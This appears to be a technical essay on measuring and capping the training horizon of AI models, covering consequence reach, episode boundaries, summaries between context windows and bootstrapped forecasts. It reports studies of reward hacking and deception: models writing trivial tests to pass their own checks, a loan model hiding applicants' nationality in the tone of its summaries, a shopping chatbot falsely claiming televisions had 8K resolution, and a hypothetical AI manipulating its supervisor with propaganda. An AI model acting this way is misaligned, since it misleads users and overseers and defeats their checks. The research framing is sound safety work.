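The start and end times of an attempt don't show which events in between could change its reward. For example, a streaming service might train a model to recommend films in about 50 tokens. The model gets a reward of 1 if the user opens the app again within 30 days and 0 otherwise. It writes for less than a second and takes one environment step, so this would count as very short-horizon training under a cap on tokens, steps or generation time. But the reward depends on what the user does over the next month.

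The consequence reach of an action runs to the last effect that can still change its reward, so here it is 30 days.

### Finding the last event that counts

An auditor can work out the reach of an action in four steps:

1. List every input to the reward.
2. For each input, find the last event it depends on and write down when that event happens.
3. Ask whether the action could have influenced that event. If it couldn't, go back to the latest event that it could have influenced.
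4. Take the longest gap between the action and any event that remains.

Steps 1 to 3 look for the same paths from action to reward as Everitt and colleagues' diagrams.

Suppose the streaming service's reward also deducts points for long text and adds a small bonus if the user clicks within ten minutes. It then subtracts the return rate of similar users who got no recommendation, to correct for things like holidays.

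| Input to the reward | Last event it depends on | Could the recommendation influence it? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | The model stops writing | Yes | None |
| Click bonus | The tenth minute ends | Yes | 10 minutes |
| Return within 30 days | Day 30 ends | Yes | 30 days |
| Return rate of the other users | Day 30 ends | No, unless the users talk to each other | Doesn't count |

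If a reward depends on whether a user returns within 30 days, the longest gap between an action and the last event that can affect its reward is 30 days. The reward is settled on day two if the user returns then, but it isn't settled until day 30 if the user stays away. A cap should use the longest gap the set-up allows, because an auditor can work that out before training starts.

If the service calculates its scores once a week, the model's update might not come until day 36. The reach is still 30 days, since nothing that happens in the last six days can change the score.

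Reach should be measured from the moment the action leaves the model. A model might reason for 28 minutes about a proof and then submit it to a program that checks it in two seconds. The reach is two seconds, and running the model on faster chips wouldn't change it. In the month-long negotiation, the first email has a reach of about a month and the last one perhaps an hour, so a cap would have to apply to the first email.

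The list in step 1 has to include anything that can change the update, including inputs that are easy to miss, such as filters, weights and corrections that staff make by hand. For example, the streaming service might discard every recommendation that led to a complaint within 90 days and train on the rest. Complaints don't appear in the reward formula, but they determine which recommendations training can reinforce, so the reach is 90 days.

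The reach also doesn't show how much late events matter. If 50 per cent of users return within three days and another 10 per cent by day 30, the service could cut the reach from 30 days to three and still record five-sixths of the returns. The reach would still be 30 days if only one user in a thousand came back after day three. To account for this, an auditor could also report how often events after some cut-off change the reward.

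### One objective with three horizons

In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022), Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose objective is to minimize travel time. The developer can train it to stay in its lane, to cross a contested junction or to find a route across a city. They point out that the car will behave very differently in the three cases, although the objective is the same.

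For example, leaving a main road might add two minutes to a trip now and avoid a ten-minute traffic jam half an hour later. Training discourages the turn if the reward covers only the next few seconds, as it might for keeping a lane, but encourages it if the reward covers the whole trip. At the junction, the car might save ten seconds by edging forward until another driver brakes, so training can reward influencing a person even when the reward covers less than a minute. A rule that named only the objective would allow training over any of these three periods.

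Lambert and colleagues say that researchers in the lab may adjust the horizon until they get the behaviour they want. They warn that in the real world this choice also affects which harms fall on other people. A car that takes a shortcut through a quiet street saves its passenger time, but its reward does not include the noise residents hear.

An effect can relate to the reward in three ways. It can happen and then change the reward, as when the user returns on day 20. Someone can predict it and base the reward on the prediction, as when an employee scores the recommendation by how likely she thinks the user is to return. Or it can happen without changing the reward, as when the user stays up too late watching the film and fails an exam.

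The failed exam doesn't count towards the reach, however serious it is, because training gives the model no credit or blame for it. Lambert and colleagues give the example of a news recommender trained to get clicks, which may lead editors to write more clickbait. A horizon cap can't prevent this kind of harm. But side effects sometimes affect the reward. In another of their examples, a smart thermostat changes how warmly people dress and how much electricity their appliances use, which may affect the temperature it measures. Similarly, if the user who failed the exam blames the app and stays away for a month, the failed exam does count towards the reach.

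The hardest case is the employee's prediction. If only real events count, the last event is her decision about the score, perhaps a minute after the model writes the recommendation, even though her prediction covers the whole month.

### Can one-step training recreate long-term incentives?

MONA, the one-step training method with approval rewards, relies on predictions of this kind. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that such training could bring back the incentives it is meant to remove. Filan (2025) raised this argument with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, in a podcast interview.

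In Ngo's example, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor scores each paragraph by how much it will help the finished book. To score the first paragraph, she imagines how the book will continue. Suppose the AI is working towards a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. If she imagines that novel in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade her, or she may expect the book to sell. Either way, she gives the first paragraph a high score, and training reinforces the first step of a long manipulative plan.

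We can make the general point exact. Let M(s, a) be the score that the supervisor gives action a in situation s. For any such scores, we can define a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. Long-horizon training on R then favours the same actions as one-step training on M.

On the lemonade stand, suppose the owner can foresee everything and scores each option by the most coins it can lead to over the five days. Posters on day one score 56. Selling on day one scores 52, because the best continuation is to put up posters on day two, which gives 10 + 42. One-step training on these scores favours posters, just as five-day training does. With γ = 1, the formula gives

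R(posters) = 56 − 56 = 0

R(selling) = 52 − 42 = 10

These are the ordinary coins for day one. Her scores contain the whole five-day incentive, even though training looks only one step ahead.

In a closely related result, Farquhar and colleagues prove that one-step training produces a policy that is optimal for the whole task if the approval equals the reward that an optimal policy would go on to earn. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well. But when the reward is flawed, the optimal policy exploits the flaw. For example, if the owner scored plans strictly by the coins they bring in, locking her out on day one would score 40, and letting her close the stand after day two would score 20.

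So one-step training protects her only if she refuses to approve of the lock-out. MONA's developers expect overseers would usually refuse. Lindner told Filan that the early steps of a reward hack tend to look very strange for the task. An overseer may not work out what a strange action is for, but she will see no reason to give it extra credit. If it scores even slightly lower than a normal action, training discourages it.

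Filan was sceptical because this relies on the overseer having the right biases. Lindner partly agreed. In the experiment where a model writes tests for its own code, he thought the AI grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although it was instructed only to check that tests were correct. He thought this was probably the main reason the model trained with MONA didn't write trivial tests. With a grader that scored both kinds equally, the result would depend on which tests the model already tended to write. Lindner considered the biased grader a reasonable stand-in for a person, who would also find trivial tests odd.

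Ngo also argued that if the supervisor can't imagine the later chapters in any detail, the propaganda can't influence her, but she can't reward plans that depend on details either. To train an AI to build a rocket, she would have to approve of making certain bolts months before anyone needs them. Ngo thought that engineering generally requires more precise predictions than persuasion does. If so, a supervisor who could train a useful agent could also imagine enough to be manipulated.

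One solution is for the agent to explain what the bolts are for. Farquhar and colleagues allow this, but warn that it gives the agent more opportunity to mislead the overseer within a single step. Rewarding predicted effects also still differs from rewarding observed ones. Propaganda that works on readers is rewarded if the reward depends on actual sales, whether or not the overseer thought of it, but if the reward depends on her approval, it is rewarded only if she foresees a book she likes. Using her approval therefore rules out hacks that nobody would think of, which are the ones Farquhar and colleagues worry about most.

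### Six ways of producing approval

The protection that approval gives depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods of producing approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies each method to the decision to put up posters on day one.

| Method | Where the owner's approval comes from | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecast of her own plan | She predicts how she would run the stand for the rest of the week, and whether posters would help | Until she decides |
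| 2. Forecast of the action's value | She predicts how useful posters will be if the program carries on | Until she decides |
| 3. A better forecaster | She asks a prediction market or a research team | Until the forecast arrives |
| 4. She finishes the task | She runs the stand for the remaining days, in a simulator or for real, and counts the coins | Five simulated or real days |
| 5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator | The program runs a simulated stand, and she counts the coins | Five simulated days |
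| 6. Recreated reinforcement learning | The program runs the real stand, and she calculates the ordinary return | Five real days |

The first method is very safe but restrictive, since the owner must be able to carry out the whole plan herself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if her forecasts are accurate and training works perfectly, the program will earn at least as much as she would. They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have come up with. They also used it in their main experiments.

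The third method requires the owner to trust the forecasters. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market for the loan task, where the model is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. Traders might notice that the model has hidden the nationality in its summary and correctly predict a high reward. They have no reason to mention that this is cheating, so the overseer would reward the hack without knowing it.

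The fourth method gives the program an incentive to nudge the owner into completing a hack for it. With a perfect simulator, the fifth method creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. Its one advantage is that the program gets no credit for exploiting anything the simulator leaves out. The sixth method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, so it has no safety benefit.

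Under Farquhar and colleagues' rule, an overseer may put any amount of effort into forecasting an action's consequences, even a whole research project, but her approval must not depend on observing what the action led to. A reward labelled "approval" may still break this rule, so an auditor has to find out what the overseer had seen when she gave it.

### How a completed rollout brought back the loan hack

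Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on an outcome, using their loan task, in which the model decides from its own summary of an application. They labelled each generated application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30 per cent of the labels at random. They made every applicant with a final "accept" label Welsh and every other applicant English. An applicant's finances therefore predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and their nationality predicted it every time.

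A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

compared with 1.0 for a model that used it.

In the main experiment, one-step training rewarded the summary only for not mentioning nationality, and the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality. For the new test, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summary to a frozen model, which training no longer changes, to make the loan decision. The frozen model's score became the approval for the summary. Training still covered only one step, and the model being trained had no later step of its own to coordinate with.

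The hack still came back, because the summary writer learned to make its summaries more positive or more negative depending on nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed too. The frozen model couldn't learn a secret code, so the summary writer learned to use signals that model already responded to.

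Farquhar and colleagues also tested how much the hack under ordinary reinforcement learning depended on coordination between the two steps. They gave the trained model's summaries to a frozen model and measured how much the reward fell. Early in training the drop was small, so the summaries were mostly exploiting reactions that any such model would have. The drop grew later because the trained model was getting better at reading its own hints. The early version of the hack therefore required very little planning across steps, and approval based on a frozen model can reintroduce that version.

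The reach-finding procedure correctly identifies the frozen model's decision as an event that the summary could influence. But that decision comes only seconds after the summary, so a cap of one day, or even one minute, would allow this training. A time limit on reach can't stop hacks that work quickly.

### Why longer reach can make a model more honest

Extending the reach sometimes reduces deception. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on what to buy. Developers often ask users to rate such a chatbot as soon as the conversation ends. At that point users can only guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence their guess. One model trained on immediate ratings told a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution that two of the options had it, when neither did.

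Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating. A simulated customer chooses a product, and a second model simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution. The chatbot can still influence which product the customer chooses, but it can't change what the product is like. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

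They tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the advice from 1 to 5 before and after they learned whether their purchase met their needs. The utility score in the table is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
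|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have missed the difference. The effect on sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, was much smaller. On a general test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight 0.667.

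Farquhar and colleagues reply that sycophancy is a single-step hack, and that hindsight feedback fixes it but risks bringing back multi-step hacks. For future superhuman models, they think it is safer to keep using forecasts and to fight sycophancy by helping people evaluate answers better. They cite their loan experiment as an example of what can go wrong.

In both experiments, a model's text influenced someone else's decision, and the result of that decision determined the reward. In the shop, the final rating mostly reflected whether the customer got what they needed, so honest advice earned more reward. In the loan task, the final score favoured using nationality, so the model earned more by hiding it in the summary. Basing the reward on a later measurement helps when that measurement is harder to manipulate than the first impression, and makes things worse when it isn't. Liang and colleagues'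 chatbots had little opportunity to interfere with the later measurement, but a highly capable agent that spends a month with a customer would have much more.

A strict cap would therefore sometimes do harm by stopping developers from penalizing lies that users discover a week later. Developers could still ask experts to check the advice immediately, but the experts would have to catch the lies themselves.

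### Which predictions and simulations should count

The simplest rule would count only events that really happen, as Carlsmith does when he defines the incentivized episode. It would leave a large loophole. The streaming service could use last year's records to build a program that predicts from the text of a recommendation whether the user will return. It could then reward the model immediately for the predicted return. The reach would fall from 30 days to about a second. If the program predicts well, though, training would favour mostly the same recommendations, including any manipulative ones that worked last year. (The model would get no credit for inventing a new trick that the program didn't recognize.)

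OpenAI Five has a similar problem, because a learned forecast replaced all rewards beyond each 34-second segment of play. If only real events count, none of its actions reached more than 34 seconds ahead.

The opposite rule would count every prediction at its full length. An engineer who approves code because it will be easy to maintain is thinking years ahead, so her approval would count as reaching years ahead. The rule would forbid approval rewards, which are the main alternative to training on long-term outcomes.

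As a compromise, the rule could depend on how the prediction was made. If a developer fits a predictor to recorded outcomes, or runs the action forward in a simulator, the rule would count the period that the records or the simulation cover. If a person or an AI judges whether the action makes sense without seeing its results, the rule would count only the time until the judgement. This would permit the first three of the six methods, provided the forecasters in the third make this kind of judgement. For the other three, the full period would count.

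The line won't always be clear. A manager who sees the sales figures every month will gradually approve more of whatever raised sales, much as a predictor fitted to those figures would. An AI overseer may have learned from outcome data in its own training. The developer would at least have to disclose what data an AI overseer learned from, and whether that data included results of the trained model's own actions.

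Rewarding a model based on judgements rather than outcomes isn't necessarily harmless either. Carlsmith thinks that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even if the episodes are short. The compromise limits how far training follows real or simulated results, but a developer could still use approval to train a model to pursue long-term goals.

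The drafter must also decide whether to count simulated or real time. The customer's disappointment with the television might come a week later in simulated time but a second later in real time. A rule that counted real time would allow training on this example, but also on simulated years of business. Counting simulated time would restrict both, unless the drafter exempted simulations like the television purchase, where the model takes no further action after its advice.

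### How consequence reach does on the four tests

Of the measures so far, consequence reach follows the incentive for long-range planning most closely. It gives the 50-token recommendation a larger number than a 100,000-token proof. Unlike elapsed time, it excludes waiting time that can't affect the reward. Its main weaknesses as a measure of the incentive are that a tiny late reward counts as much as a large one, and that fast multi-step hacks have a very short reach.

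A cap on reach also allows most of the harmless training that other caps would forbid, such as long mathematical reasoning and games against a copy of the program. It still counts some slow but fairly safe tasks as long. A model that plans when to water a field, and earns its reward from the harvest, might have a reach of five months. This task is fairly safe because the model can't deceive the crops, though it could deceive the person who weighs them.

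A developer can't lower the reach by using shorter text, longer scripts or faster chips, but replacing real outcomes with predictions or simulations would lower it unless the rule counts those too. How the rule treats predictions is therefore as important as the number of days in the cap.

The reach is also the hardest of the measures to compute. A token limit is a single setting, whereas the reach requires a complete list of what affects each update and a judgement about what the action could have influenced. The developer is best placed to make that list but has an incentive to leave things out. An auditor could count every event unless the developer shows that the action couldn't have affected it. If the records are too poor for that, the auditor can instead use the time from the action to the model's last update.

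## Deciding where an episode begins and ends

Whatever unit a cap uses, somebody has to decide where counting starts and stops. Suppose a rule limits episodes to one day, and a developer trains a model on month-long projects. The developer could split each project's record at every midnight and report thirty one-day episodes. If a reward on day 30 still strengthens actions from day 1, the training horizon is still a month.

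An episode can extend beyond a single token even in ordinary language-model training, where it seems natural to treat each next-token prediction as a separate episode. Carlsmith notes that this training also pushes a transformer, the network design behind most language models, to use some of its computation at one token to predict tokens beyond the next one.

Developers mostly cut up long attempts for practical reasons, such as saving memory. An auditor has to know how each kind of cut works to tell whether it shortens the horizon of the model's incentives.

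### Summaries between context windows

When OpenAI released GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max in November 2025, it called the model its first "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compaction. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI assigned rewards across the windows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes one reward that covered a whole rollout. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the model was working, and the model earned a reward if it didn't undo them. (Such a rollout could still have fitted into one window.)

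Published methods show how a single reward can train every window. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a small model to solve maths problems in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, a program deletes the model's reasoning except for the last 4,000 tokens and roughly the first hundred. The model then continues from the question and what remains, and writes up to 4,000 more tokens. With five chunks it can reason for

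8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens

although it never has much more than 8,000 in view. A correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Every token in every chunk then gets the same advantage, as it would under GRPO with an unbroken trace, so the first chunk gets credit for an answer that comes four chunks later. In another run, the researchers allowed 23 chunks, or 96,000 tokens. If a developer called each chunk an episode, both runs would count as 8,000 tokens long.

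The deletions even give the model something extra to plan for, because it has to end each chunk with notes on whatever it will need after the deletion. Those notes bring no reward when the model writes them and lead to reward only through later chunks, like the posters at the lemonade stand.

Developers have a strong reason to train in chunks, because the computation needed to process an unbroken trace grows with the square of its length. For traces averaging 94,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 27 months on one H100 chip without chunks and 7 months with them.

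*CompactionRL* uses the same principle for its coding agents. One reward for completing the task trains both the agent's work and its summaries, with no separate reward for a good summary. The summaries grew longer and more detailed during training. With the same model doing the work, the success rate on software repairs ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 per cent depending on which model wrote the summaries.

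Training code can make the final reward look closer than it is. Suppose an agent takes an action 20,000 tokens before its first summary, then writes another 100,000 tokens. If the code processes each segment separately and puts the final reward at the end of each one, the reward appears to be 20,000 tokens away from the action instead of 120,000. *CompactionRL* corrects for this by multiplying the advantages in a segment by

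(γλ)^N

where N is the number of tokens the agent writes in later segments, and λ is a second number between 0 and 1 that reduces the credit for distant results. Leaving out this correction lowered the success rate on software repairs from 66.4 to 63.0 per cent. The early action gets credit for the final result in both versions. But an auditor who read the uncorrected code would find a reward at the end of every segment, and could easily mistake the segments for separate episodes.

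Developers already use these methods in products. *CompactionRL* was part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, a March 2026 blog post from the software company Cursor, describe training a coding model through its own summaries. They say this lets the model learn from attempts much longer than its context window, on tasks that take hundreds of actions.

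A developer can't shorten the horizon just by leaving the summaries out of the update. *CompactionRL* tested this, and the agent improved on its starting point because the final reward still trained the work in every segment. To make each segment a separate episode, the developer would have to reward it only for what happens before the summary.

A model's use of summaries doesn't prove that it was trained on long horizons either. *Reasoning Cache*, a 2026 conference paper, combines short-horizon reinforcement learning with repeated summarizing. The resulting models can reason for about ten times as long as they did in training.

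### Attempts that pause and resume

Reinforcement learning for language models usually alternates between generating a batch of attempts and updating the model. A few very long attempts can delay the whole batch, which slows training considerably because generating attempts takes more than 90 per cent of training time, according to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026).

*APRIL* (2025) describes a common solution. The developer starts more attempts than the update needs and stops generating once enough have finished. The finished attempts go into the update, and the system stores the unfinished ones for the updated model to continue in the next round. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, describes a similar system, in which an attempt enters an update only once it is complete. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026)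 credits this technique with making it practical to train the model Kimi k1.5 at a context length of 128,000 tokens.

If the system generates at most 8,000 tokens per attempt in each round, an attempt that takes five rounds will appear in the log as five pieces. As *BAPO* (2025) points out, these pieces may come from several different versions of the model. They should still be counted as one episode rather than five short ones, because they share one score.

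The horizon then depends on which pieces the developer trains on. If the update uses all 40,000 tokens, the first piece gets credit for a result that arrives four rounds later, and the episode is 40,000 tokens long. (Older versions generated most of the text, but the algorithm can adjust for this by comparing how likely each token was under the old version and the new one.) If the developer trains only on the last piece and treats the rest as fixed input, only those 8,000 tokens get credit, so the training horizon is a fifth as long even though the attempt is the same length.

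An episode begins with the earliest token that the update makes more or less likely, even if an older version of the model wrote that token. So an episode can begin well before the round in which the update happens.

### Forecasts in place of later rewards

A developer could also train on windows of ten steps and never use a reward from outside the window. That sounds like a ten-step horizon. But many algorithms, including OpenAI Five's, add a forecast at the end:

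r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹r₁₀ + γ¹⁰V(s₁₁)

The last term is the value function V, which here forecasts the rewards after step ten. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

On the lemonade stand, take windows of two days, with γ = 1 and a program that sells on every day after the first. Without a forecast, posters on day one score 0 + 14 = 14 and selling scores 20, so training favours selling. An accurate forecast at the end of day two is 42 coins if the posters are up and 30 if they aren't. With it, the totals are

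posters: 0 + 14 + 42 = 56

selling: 10 + 10 + 30 = 50

which are the same as in five-day training. The two-day window has made no difference to what the program has an incentive to do.

The forecast can develop from windows of a single day. If the posters are up and V starts at zero, the first update sets the value of day five to 14 coins. The value of day four then becomes 14 + 14 = 28, and the value of day three becomes 14 + 28 = 42. Each update uses only one day's coins, but the forecast comes to cover all the remaining days.

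Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between a task that really ends and a training run that stops at a time limit. If the time limit is only there to give the program more varied practice, they recommend training V towards

r, if the task has really ended

r + γV(s′), otherwise, including when time runs out

where s′ is the next situation. They applied this to a simulated hopping robot, which trained in episodes of only 200 steps. It learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. On paper its episodes were 200 steps long, but its training objective had no such limit.

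When the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues drop the forecast at the end and tell the program how much time remains. Leaving out the time can let later rewards leak in, as they show with a small grid that has a goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move costs 1 point and episodes last three steps. A program that doesn't know the time can't learn that a goal is too far away to reach. For cells that aren't next to a goal, the learned value is

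v = ⅔(−1 + 0.99v′) − ⅓

where v′ is the value of the best neighbouring cell. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. The formula then gives about 31 for a cell two moves away, 20 for three and 12 for four. No three-step episode can reach the goal from four moves away, but the program still heads for it. Methods that use only the rewards from completed episodes, with no forecast, don't have this particular leak. GRPO is one of them, but *CompactionRL* uses a learned forecast.

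A real ending also has the disadvantage that a program can learn to ignore what happens after the episode. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a program can jump into a trap, which earns 1 point immediately and loses 1 point on every later step. If the program knows when the episode ends, it learns to jump at the last moment, so that the losses fall outside the episode. A coding model trained under a strict cap could similarly learn to write software that passes its tests but breaks a week later.

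### Files, memories and users that persist

The posters on the lemonade stand stay up overnight, so they would link one day's episode to the next. A language model can create the same kind of link by leaving notes in a file or changing what a regular user expects. Whether training rewards the model for creating that link depends on the algorithm.

Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Always taking earns 1 point a day, and always giving earns 10. If each day really is a separate episode, training should favour taking.

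In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran this kind of test with smaller payoffs. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point today and raises it by one point tomorrow.

| | Defects today | Cooperates today |
|---|---|---|
| Defected yesterday | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated yesterday | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the day itself, but an agent that always defects averages −½, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The agent can't see what it did the day before. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so that the algorithm would nominally count only the current day's reward. An algorithm passes the test if the agent learns to defect.

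A basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE passed. It multiplies each day's reward by the direction that would make that day's action more likely:

r · ∇ log π(a)

Yesterday's cooperation adds one point to r whichever action the agent takes today. Carlsmith wondered whether such lucky days might still strengthen cooperation, since the agent would get more than it expected. For a fixed policy they don't, because the extra point multiplies a term that averages to zero:

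Σ π(a) · ∇ log π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇ 1 = 0, summed over both actions

The half-point advantage of defecting remains, and the agent learns to defect.

Q-learning was less reliable. In this version, the agent averages the rewards it has received for each action. It chooses at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the action with the higher average. Although the averages contained only same-day rewards, the agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Carlsmith puts the cooperation rate in two of these runs at almost 90 per cent.

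This happens because the agent tends to repeat itself. While it cooperates, it usually gets 0 points. If it switches to defecting, it gains half a point on the first day and loses half a point on each day after that. The average for defecting soon falls below the average for cooperating, and the agent switches back. In the cooperating runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. In the other runs, they settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, so the agent kept defecting.

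The agent always learned to defect unless it had a favourable start. Krueger and colleagues gave it one invented memory of losing half a point by defecting, and started it as if it had cooperated the day before. Once the agent was cooperating, it could continue to do so even in runs of 50,000 steps.

Population-based training had a stronger effect. This method trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent used the one-day REINFORCE update that passes the test by itself. The agents often cooperated when the population was large and replacement was frequent. One reason is that the method ranks agents by their reward on a particular day, which depends on what they did the day before. When Krueger and colleagues instead used an outer method that maximized total reward over a set number of days, agents cooperated only if that number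 was greater than one.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when it replaced agents every day. In a population of five agents that all cooperate and earn 0, one might switch to defecting and earn half a point. The method then copies it over another agent. The next day the copy earns half a point, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector loses half a point. The method now copies the new defector over the old one, and the same thing happens again, so defecting never spreads beyond two of the five agents.

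Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, where the articles shown change what users like and which users come back. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users more. This setup is closer to what a company might do by accident, such as repeatedly keeping whichever version of a model performs best with the same customers. Carlsmith expects that in many cases such outer layers of selection will be much weaker than the gradient updates. That seems right when a developer picks one of twenty saved models at the end of training, but less so when a system selects automatically every few hours.

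One remedy, called context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent gets the benefit of its cooperation. It reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in the simple tests but didn't help with the recommender. I also expect it to do little for parallel attempts by one language model, because the attempts all share the same parameters, so the model that cooperated still gets the benefit.

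### Running the test on a training system

A developer can use the same two choices to check a proposed boundary:

1. Build a task where one option earns slightly more in the present episode and the other adds a larger reward to the next.
2. Carry the effect across the boundary in the way the real training would, such as through a notes file, a summary or a simulated user.
3. Train with the full system, including any stored attempts, forecasts and automatic selection between models.
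4. Repeat the training with the effect removed, and compare how often the model chooses the second option.

The comparison in step 4 is important for language models, whose training data includes a lot of text about cooperation and which may cooperate for reasons unrelated to the reward. Neutral names for the options would also help.

The developer also needs to run the test enough times. If a system fails in a third of runs, as Q-learning did, five runs will all pass about 13 per cent of the time. With thirty runs, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 1 in 190,000. The developer should also vary the starting point, since the failures depended on how the agent started. Any failure shows that the boundary isn't real, though a pass is evidence only about this small task.

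### A rule for the boundary

A cap could define the end of an episode as follows:

**An episode ends only where no later reward can alter the update for an earlier action.**

"Later reward" has to include forecasts of that reward, such as V, and "update" has to include replacing one model with a copy of another. Q-learning shows why the rule should require the two-choice test as well as an inspection of the code. In the code, each day's reward goes only into the average for that day's action. But cooperating on Monday raises Tuesday's reward, and if the agent also cooperates on Tuesday, that higher reward raises the average for cooperating, which leads the agent to cooperate again.

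| Where the developer proposes to end the episode | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| When the context window is full | The segment's update uses no reward from later segments |
| When an attempt pauses | Earlier pieces stay out of all later updates |
| At a time limit | The update includes no forecast of rewards beyond the limit, and any forecast inside it accounts for the time left |
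| At the end of a conversation or working day | Nothing the model can change carries over, or the system passes the two-choice test |

An episode under this rule can be much longer than the horizon of any single action. Under the M-step objective, for example, at almost every point in the task a later reward can still count toward some earlier action, so the episode may last until the task ends. A cap on consequence reach would allow this training because it applies to each action separately, while a cap on total tokens, steps or clock time would count the whole task.

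The rule could also turn a whole training run into one episode, if the same users stay throughout and the developer keeps selecting the model that does best with them. Treating the run as one episode fairly describes the incentive if the selection is strong. If the selection is very weak, the drafter could set a threshold, such as the largest difference in cooperation that the two-choice test may find between the real system and the version with the effect removed.

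## Testing whether a shorter horizon yields less long-range planning

A trained model might plan past the end of an episode even when the boundary between episodes removes the incentive to do so. To find out how much the horizon matters, a researcher can train the same model twice on the same task with the same rewards, changing only the optimization horizon, which is the number of later steps whose rewards can change the update for an action. The researcher then checks which version has learned plans whose rewards come late.

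In the lemonade stand example, both programs would run the stand for five days at a time. For each choice, one would get credit for three days of coins, counting the day of the choice, and the other for four. The researcher would then compare how often each program put up posters. The episodes have to stay the same length, because a program trained only on three-day episodes would also have learned less about days four and five.

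The researcher also needs a second measure of success, one not used in training, to tell good work from a harmful plan that earns a high reward.

### Tests that the model writes for itself

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. In their coding task, the model first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes the program. A second, frozen model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. The program's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 points for each character of code.

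Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the tests that the model wrote earlier includes both their own score and the program's score, while under MONA it includes only their own. The two versions otherwise use the same task, length limits and graders.

Over ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on hidden tests that played no part in training. MONA's programs did much better on those tests.

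In the transcripts, both versions wrote better programs after 300 to 400 training steps than at the start, but the ordinary version's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word, it tested single words and an empty string, while the MONA version also tested whole sentences, single letters and a blank space. After about 500 steps, when asked to sort a list of numbers, the ordinary version wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which saved eight characters, or 0.016 points, compared with sorting it. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that this small saving made the behaviour especially strong. Later in training, the ordinary version's programs returned a constant.

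Both versions tried such tricks during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced them. A cap on tokens, steps or clock time per episode would treat the two versions alike, since those limits were the same for both. They differed only in whether a later score could change the update for an earlier action. This is good evidence that a cap should limit how far back a score can affect updates, rather than how long an attempt lasts. The second score came soon after the first, so the result isn't evidence about long delays.

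Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions, which left room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried.

### Loan decisions

In the loan task, a model that ignores the applicant's nationality, as it should, can average at most about 0.4. Over five runs of each method, MONA came close to this maximum, while ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it.

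To check why, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer that counted as correct. The ordinary version's reward fell sharply, while MONA's didn't. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The ordinary version's summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the summary described her margin as extremely low and in need of careful consideration.

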